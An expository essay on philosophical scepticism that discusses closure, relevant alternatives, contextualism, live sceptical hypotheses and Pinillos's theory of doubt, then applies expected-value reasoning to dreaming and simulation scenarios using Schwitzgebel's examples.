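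A different explanation is that your evidence about the ticket is merely statistical, whereas you remember parking the car. Huemer doubts that anyone can draw this distinction clearly, and thinks it would rule out too many ordinary beliefs. It could also have the odd result that you are justified in believing that there is a table, but not that you aren't in a simulation without tables. You see the table, so your evidence for it isn't merely statistical. But if you reject the Matrix hypothesis because only a small proportion of possible simulators would choose a life like yours, your evidence against it looks very much like your evidence about the ticket.

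Silva also mentions a version of the threshold view on which belief requires complete confidence. This version avoids the problem, since nobody should be completely confident that ticket 1 will lose. But it means that anyone who gives the Matrix hypothesis a credence of even one in a billion doesn't believe that there is a table, which doesn't seem to fit what people ordinarily mean by "believe".

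### The closure argument

According to the principle of closure, if you know something and see that it entails something else, you can know that too. This principle supports the first premise of the usual sceptical argument, which here is that if you know there is a table, you can know that you aren't in a simulation without tables. The second premise is that you can't know you aren't in such a simulation, and the conclusion is that you don't know there is a table.

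Credences obey a similar principle, which White used in his objection to dogmatism. In the example, your credence that you aren't in the simulation is 0.99, just above your credence of 0.98901 that there is a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on scepticism formulates closure for degrees of justification in the same way. This version doesn't establish scepticism, because both degrees can be high. To show that you lack knowledge, the sceptic has to defend the second premise.

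Infallibilists accept the second premise because they think knowledge requires evidence that leaves no possibility of error. If they are right, and your evidence is only how things look, then a credence of one in a billion in the Matrix hypothesis deprives you of knowledge just as a credence of 0.5 would. For this reason, most epistemologists are fallibilists, who think you can know something even though your evidence leaves some chance that it is false.

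A fallibilist can say you know both that there is a table and that you aren't in the simulation. The sceptic may object that if you were in the simulation, you would have the same experiences and wouldn't know you weren't in it. According to the encyclopedia, you would lack knowledge in that case because your belief would be false, which doesn't show that your evidence is too weak when the belief is true. That seems right, but knowledge must require more than truth and high probability. If ticket 1 loses, your belief that it would lose was true and had a probability of 0.999, yet most people would say you didn't know it.

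Fred Dretske thought that you need evidence only against the relevant alternatives to what you believe. In his best-known example, you take your son to the zoo, see some striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras", and tell him that they are zebras. You seem to know this, but you can't tell by looking that they aren't mules the zoo has cleverly disguised, since disguised mules would look the same. Dretske concluded that you know they are zebras without knowing that they aren't disguised mules, and that closure is therefore false. Gail Stine agreed that you need no evidence against irrelevant alternatives, but she kept closure by holding that you know they are false without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on closure, Dretske thought that theories of relevant alternatives lead "naturally" but "not inevitably" to denying closure.

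The zebra example isn't enough to refute closure. Closure doesn't require that the same evidence support both beliefs, and you probably have other evidence that the animals aren't disguised mules, such as what you know about how zoos work. Such evidence is harder to find against the Matrix hypothesis, so philosophers have looked for it in the simplicity of the real-world hypothesis or the likely motives of simulators.

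Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge also conflicts with closure. He held that you know something only if you wouldn't believe it if it were false. If the table weren't there, it would most likely be because someone had moved it, and you would see an empty space. So you can know that it is there. But if you were in the Matrix, you would still believe that you weren't, so you can't know that you aren't. Nozick's condition seems too strict, however. Suppose you leave a glass of iced lemonade in the hot sun and go inside for half an hour. You surely know that it is no longer ice-cold. Yet if some bizarre accident had kept it ice-cold, you would still believe that it had warmed up.

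Ernest Sosa proposed instead that a belief must be safe, meaning that you couldn't easily have held it on the same basis and been wrong. If you live in an ordinary world, your belief that you aren't in the Matrix is safe, so Sosa can keep closure and reject the second premise. Safety has counterexamples too. Suppose Judy is directing guests to a party down the left-hand road, but has been told to get the party moved if Michael turns up. You nearly came disguised as Michael, in which case she would have given you the same directions and they would have been wrong. Your belief about where the party is therefore isn't safe, but you still seem to know where it is.

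Contextualists think that both sides can be right because the standard for "knowing" or "being justified" changes with the conversation, just as the standard for "tall" changes when we talk about basketball players instead of ten-year-olds. On this view, you can truly say at breakfast that you know there is a table, and truly deny that you know this in a seminar on scepticism.

| Reply | Do you know that there is a table? | Do you know that you aren't in a simulation without tables? | Closure |
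|---|---|---|---|
| Infallibilism, if evidence is only how things look | No | No | Kept |
| Fallibilism with closure | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Stine's relevant alternatives | Yes | Yes, without evidence | Kept |
| Dretske, Nozick | Yes | No | Denied |
| Contextualism | Yes at breakfast, no in the seminar | Yes at breakfast, no in the seminar | Kept |

None of these replies changes how confident you should be. Even Dretske can't be more confident that the animals are zebras than that they aren't disguised mules. According to the encyclopedia, contextualists need a separate argument that we have any justification for rejecting sceptical scenarios. Without some justification, we couldn't meet even the lower standards.

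### Hypotheses that experts take seriously

Students often wonder why philosophers worry about the brain in a vat when none of them thinks it has a real chance of being true. In *Live Skeptical Hypotheses*, Frances thinks their doubt is reasonable and looks for sceptical hypotheses that do have serious support.

Frances imagines a student called Jo, who learned as a child that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. At university she discovers that many leading scientists blame a solar flare or a series of supervolcanoes, and that they have decent evidence. Jo can't refute them, but she keeps her old belief, which happens to be true. Frances thinks she no longer knows it. He calls a hypothesis "live" if many well-informed experts have examined it over the years and, on the basis of several independent kinds of evidence, judge it true or about as likely as any alternative. On his account, if you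 know that a live hypothesis conflicts with your belief, and you are no better placed than those experts to rule it out, your belief isn't knowledge.

One of Frances's examples is the theory that no ordinary physical object has a colour, which he says is close to the dominant view among colour scientists. He illustrates the theory's effect on knowledge with imaginary units of warrant. Suppose knowledge requires 1,000 units. His mother, who has never read any colour science, has 1,200 for her belief that fire engines are red. Frances has the same 1,200, but his reading has given him 400 units against that belief. That leaves him with 800, so she knows that fire engines are red and he doesn't. He doesn't mind this much, because he understands more about colour than she does.

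A Bayesian can explain Jo's case without a special category of live hypotheses. If the experts' support leads her to give the solar flare and the supervolcanoes a credence of 0.2 each, her credence in the meteorite can't be above 0.6, which is too low for knowledge on almost any view. Frances makes the stronger claim that people who can't rule out the theory about colour lose their knowledge even if the theory is nowhere near the truth. *The Failure of Frances’s Live Skepticism* (2016) argues that his argument fails on either reading of a key premise. If the premise is about what experts in fact take seriously, the argument undermines itself, and if it is about what people ought to take seriously, live hypotheses are no more threatening than the brain in a vat.

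The Matrix hypothesis probably isn't live by Frances's standard. Bostrom and Chalmers give substantial credence to the idea that we are in a simulation, but they are only two philosophers, and the case for it rests largely on one line of argument. The hypothesis could become live, as in a world Frances describes where mad scientists have seized power, newspapers have published their plans for mass kidnapping, and thousands of people vanish at night to have their brains put in vats. Even if nobody ever came for you in that world, it is doubtful that you would know there is a bicycle in your garage. In the actual world, his argument threatens your knowledge that the table is brown more than your knowledge that it is there.

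### Where sceptical doubts come from

Many people feel they can't know that sceptical scenarios are false, which is puzzling if the scenarios are so improbable. In *Why We Doubt*, Pinillos tries to identify a mental rule that produces this feeling. According to *Précis of Why We Doubt*, the rule works subconsciously and serves us well most of the time, but goes wrong in unusual cases such as global scepticism.

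*Navigating Skepticism*, by Gonnerman and Waterman, sets out the argument. The mental rule is that you know something only if your main basis for believing it would have been different had it been false. Suppose your main basis for believing that you aren't a brain in a vat is that you seem to have hands. A brain in a vat would also seem to have hands, so the rule implies that you don't know you aren't one.

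Pinillos thinks this rule is a rough substitute for a Bayesian one. Under the Bayesian rule, if you weren't confident enough of a claim to know it, and you then learn only evidence that you were certain to get if the claim was false, you still don't know the claim. This is because evidence that you would certainly have if a claim were false can't make the claim more probable, which is also the reason behind White's objection to dogmatism.

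The two rules differ when you were already confident enough. Pinillos argues that yesterday you were rationally very confident that you had hands. Since having hands rules out being a brain in a vat, you must have been at least as confident that you weren't one. So the Bayesian rule doesn't imply that you lack knowledge. If you learn that a rule of thumb has differed from the standard it was supposed to approximate, you shouldn't rely on it. A builder who judges by eye that he needs 20 feet of pipe should stop believing this when his tape measure shows 21. Pinillos concludes that you aren't justified in believing you don't know that you aren't a brain in a vat.

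Gonnerman and Waterman object that this argument works best on the people who need it least, those who confidently cite their hands as evidence. Such people won't feel the sceptical doubt in the first place, because a brain in a vat has no hands. Most people who hear about the vat instead fall back on how things seem to them. The objection seems not to address part of the argument, which relies on how confident you were yesterday that you had hands, whatever evidence you cite today.

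A better objection is that a person's earlier confidence may not have taken the possibility of being a brain in a vat into account. Someone who had never heard of this possibility had no credence in it. If she decides on reflection that it deserves a credence of 0.01, she should become less confident that she has hands. She can't use her old confidence to show that the possibility deserves less. Whether she then knows that she isn't a brain in a vat depends on whether a credence of 0.99 is enough for knowledge.

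Gonnerman and Waterman also point out that the Bayesian rule applies only if you are certain of your evidence and it entails everything else you learned in the same period. It is hard to think of natural evidence that meets both conditions and counts against being a brain in a vat. They suggest that this might help Pinillos, because if it is unclear what the Bayesian rule implies about the vat scenario, that may be enough reason not to trust the mental rule supposed to imitate it.

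Gonnerman and Waterman's main complaint is that Pinillos's psychological claims need more evidence. Pinillos relies partly on experiments in which people become less willing to say that someone knows something after the experimenter mentions a way that person could be wrong. The first such studies, in 2010, didn't find that ordinary people shared philosophers' intuitions. Later studies with different stories did find an effect, but its size varied by story and culture. Participants often still said that the person had knowledge, only less confidently, which is far from scepticism. An explanation of sceptical doubt should predict when people feel it and how strongly, and Gonnerman and Waterman don't think Pinillos has one yet.

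### When a small doubt matters to a decision

Some philosophers connect knowledge directly with action. On their view, whether you are justified in believing something depends partly on what is at stake for you. A faint memory of orange juice in the fridge may justify believing it is there if you are merely thirsty, but not if you are diabetic and need sugar quickly.

How much a doubt should affect what you do depends on what would happen if it were true, as well as on how probable it is. Suppose you are about to put a cup on the table, and you have a credence of about 0.001 that you are making an ordinary mistake and 0.01 that you are in a matrix. If the table is a flimsy stage prop, the cup may fall and break. If you are in a good simulation, the cup will seem to stay where you put it, as it always has. So the possibility of an ordinary mistake gives you more reason to be careful, even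 though it is less probable.

To compare two actions, you can calculate the expected value of each by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose that one action is better if the world is roughly as you think, and the other is better in some sceptical scenario to which you give a credence of *p*. You should choose the second action if

*p* × its advantage in the scenario > (1 − *p*) × its disadvantage otherwise

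With a credence of 0.01, the advantage must be more than 99 times as large as the disadvantage. With a credence of one in a million, it must be about a million times as large.

John Greco has written that sceptical arguments make no practical difference, since nobody who reads them becomes paralysed or lives in dread. Schwitzgebel disagrees, and gives two examples from his own life. In one, he was crossing an empty campus during winter break to borrow books about dreams. He had just been reading about people who dream that they have woken up, and his credence that he was dreaming had risen to perhaps 0.3 per cent, so he spread his arms and leapt in case he could fly.

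He later assigned values to the outcomes, assuming that if he was dreaming, he had an even chance of flying:

| | Dreaming (0.3%) | Awake (99.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | +100 if he flies, −1.05 if he doesn't | −0.1 |
| Keep walking | −1 | 0 |

The average value of leaping in a dream is 49.475, so the expected values are:

Leap: 0.003 × 49.475 + 0.997 × (−0.1) = about +0.05

Keep walking: 0.003 × (−1) + 0.997 × 0 = −0.003

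Leaping has a slightly higher expected value than walking, but only because nobody was watching and he was unusually suspicious that he was dreaming. With these values, leaping is worthwhile only if his credence that he is dreaming is above about 0.2 per cent. At his more usual 0.1 per cent, the expected value of leaping is −0.05. If people had been watching and the embarrassment had counted as −1 instead of −0.1, he should have kept walking even at 0.3 per cent.

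A second leap wouldn't have been worthwhile either. If he had an even chance of flying in a dream, failing the first time should have halved his credence that he was dreaming, to about 0.15 per cent. As Schwitzgebel notes, it should also have made him less confident that he could fly if he was dreaming.

In his other example, he was drinking tea in his garden with a book by Jorge Luis Borges when he noticed some weeds. Reading would give him 2 units of value now and 1 later. Weeding would cost him 1 now and bring him 4 later. Each came to 3, so he had no reason to prefer either. Then it occurred to him that he might be dreaming or in a short-lived simulation. He gave such scenarios a credence of 1 per cent, and supposed that in half of them the later benefits would never arrive:

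Reading: 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × (2 + 0.5) = 2.995

Weeding: 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × (−1 + 2) = 2.980

Schwitzgebel went on reading, though he admits that he may just have been looking for an excuse. The doubt had in effect reduced the value of all later benefits by half a per cent, which lowered the value of weeding more than that of reading because nearly all of weeding's value lies in the future. This decided the matter only because the two options had been exactly equal. If weeding had promised 4.02 later instead of 4, he should have weeded.

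The same reasoning does not clearly favour selfishness. Other people may not exist in a dream or a small simulation, so if your credence that your friend exists is 0.998, you should value her pleasure very slightly less than before. But many selfish choices, such as working late to advance your career, benefit you only in the long run. If your credence that your future will arrive is 0.995, you should discount your promotion more than your friend's enjoyment of a lunch you buy her today.

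A sceptical scenario can be more probable than an ordinary danger and still give you no reason to act differently. Once, as his aeroplane descended through fog and turbulence, Schwitzgebel put his chance of dying in a crash at about one in a million. He then reflected that he was at least ten times as likely to be living in a simulation that would end that day, killing him. But he had no reason to act on that thought, because he couldn't do anything to keep the simulation running.

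### Remote possibilities with enormous stakes

Expected value calculations seem to give the wrong result when a tiny probability comes with an enormous reward. Suppose you have a credence of 10⁻⁵⁰ that a being controls your world and will give you 10⁵⁰ lifetimes of pleasure if you weed the garden. The expected value of weeding is then one lifetime of pleasure, far more than you could get from an afternoon reading Borges.

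Schwitzgebel thinks you can ignore such beings, partly because they cancel out. For every being who rewards weeding, you can imagine another who rewards reading or punishes weeding, and you have no reason to think either more probable. This is a good reply to someone who mentions only one of these beings, but they have to cancel out almost exactly. If your credence in the being who rewards reading is 1 per cent lower than in the one who rewards weeding, the difference is still worth a hundredth of a lifetime of pleasure, or nearly ten months.

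He therefore adds two reasons. A reward that lasts 10²⁰ times as long may not be 10²⁰ times as good, so longer rewards may not be valuable enough to make up for their improbability. People may also reasonably care more about avoiding a nearly certain loss than about an improbable gain. Schwitzgebel would refuse a gamble with a 99.99999 per cent chance of death, even if the prize was 10¹⁰⁰ lifetimes of pleasure. He suggests that no finite reward with a probability below some threshold, perhaps 10⁻³⁰, should persuade him to accept a substantial, almost certain loss.

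It makes more sense to apply a cut-off of this kind to the total probability of all the scenarios that favour the same action for the same reason than to each scenario separately. Otherwise you could divide any scenario, including that you are dreaming, into so many versions that each fell below 10⁻³⁰, and then ignore them all. Dreams in which you can fly have a total probability of about one in a thousand, so they would still count however many kinds of flying dream you can describe.
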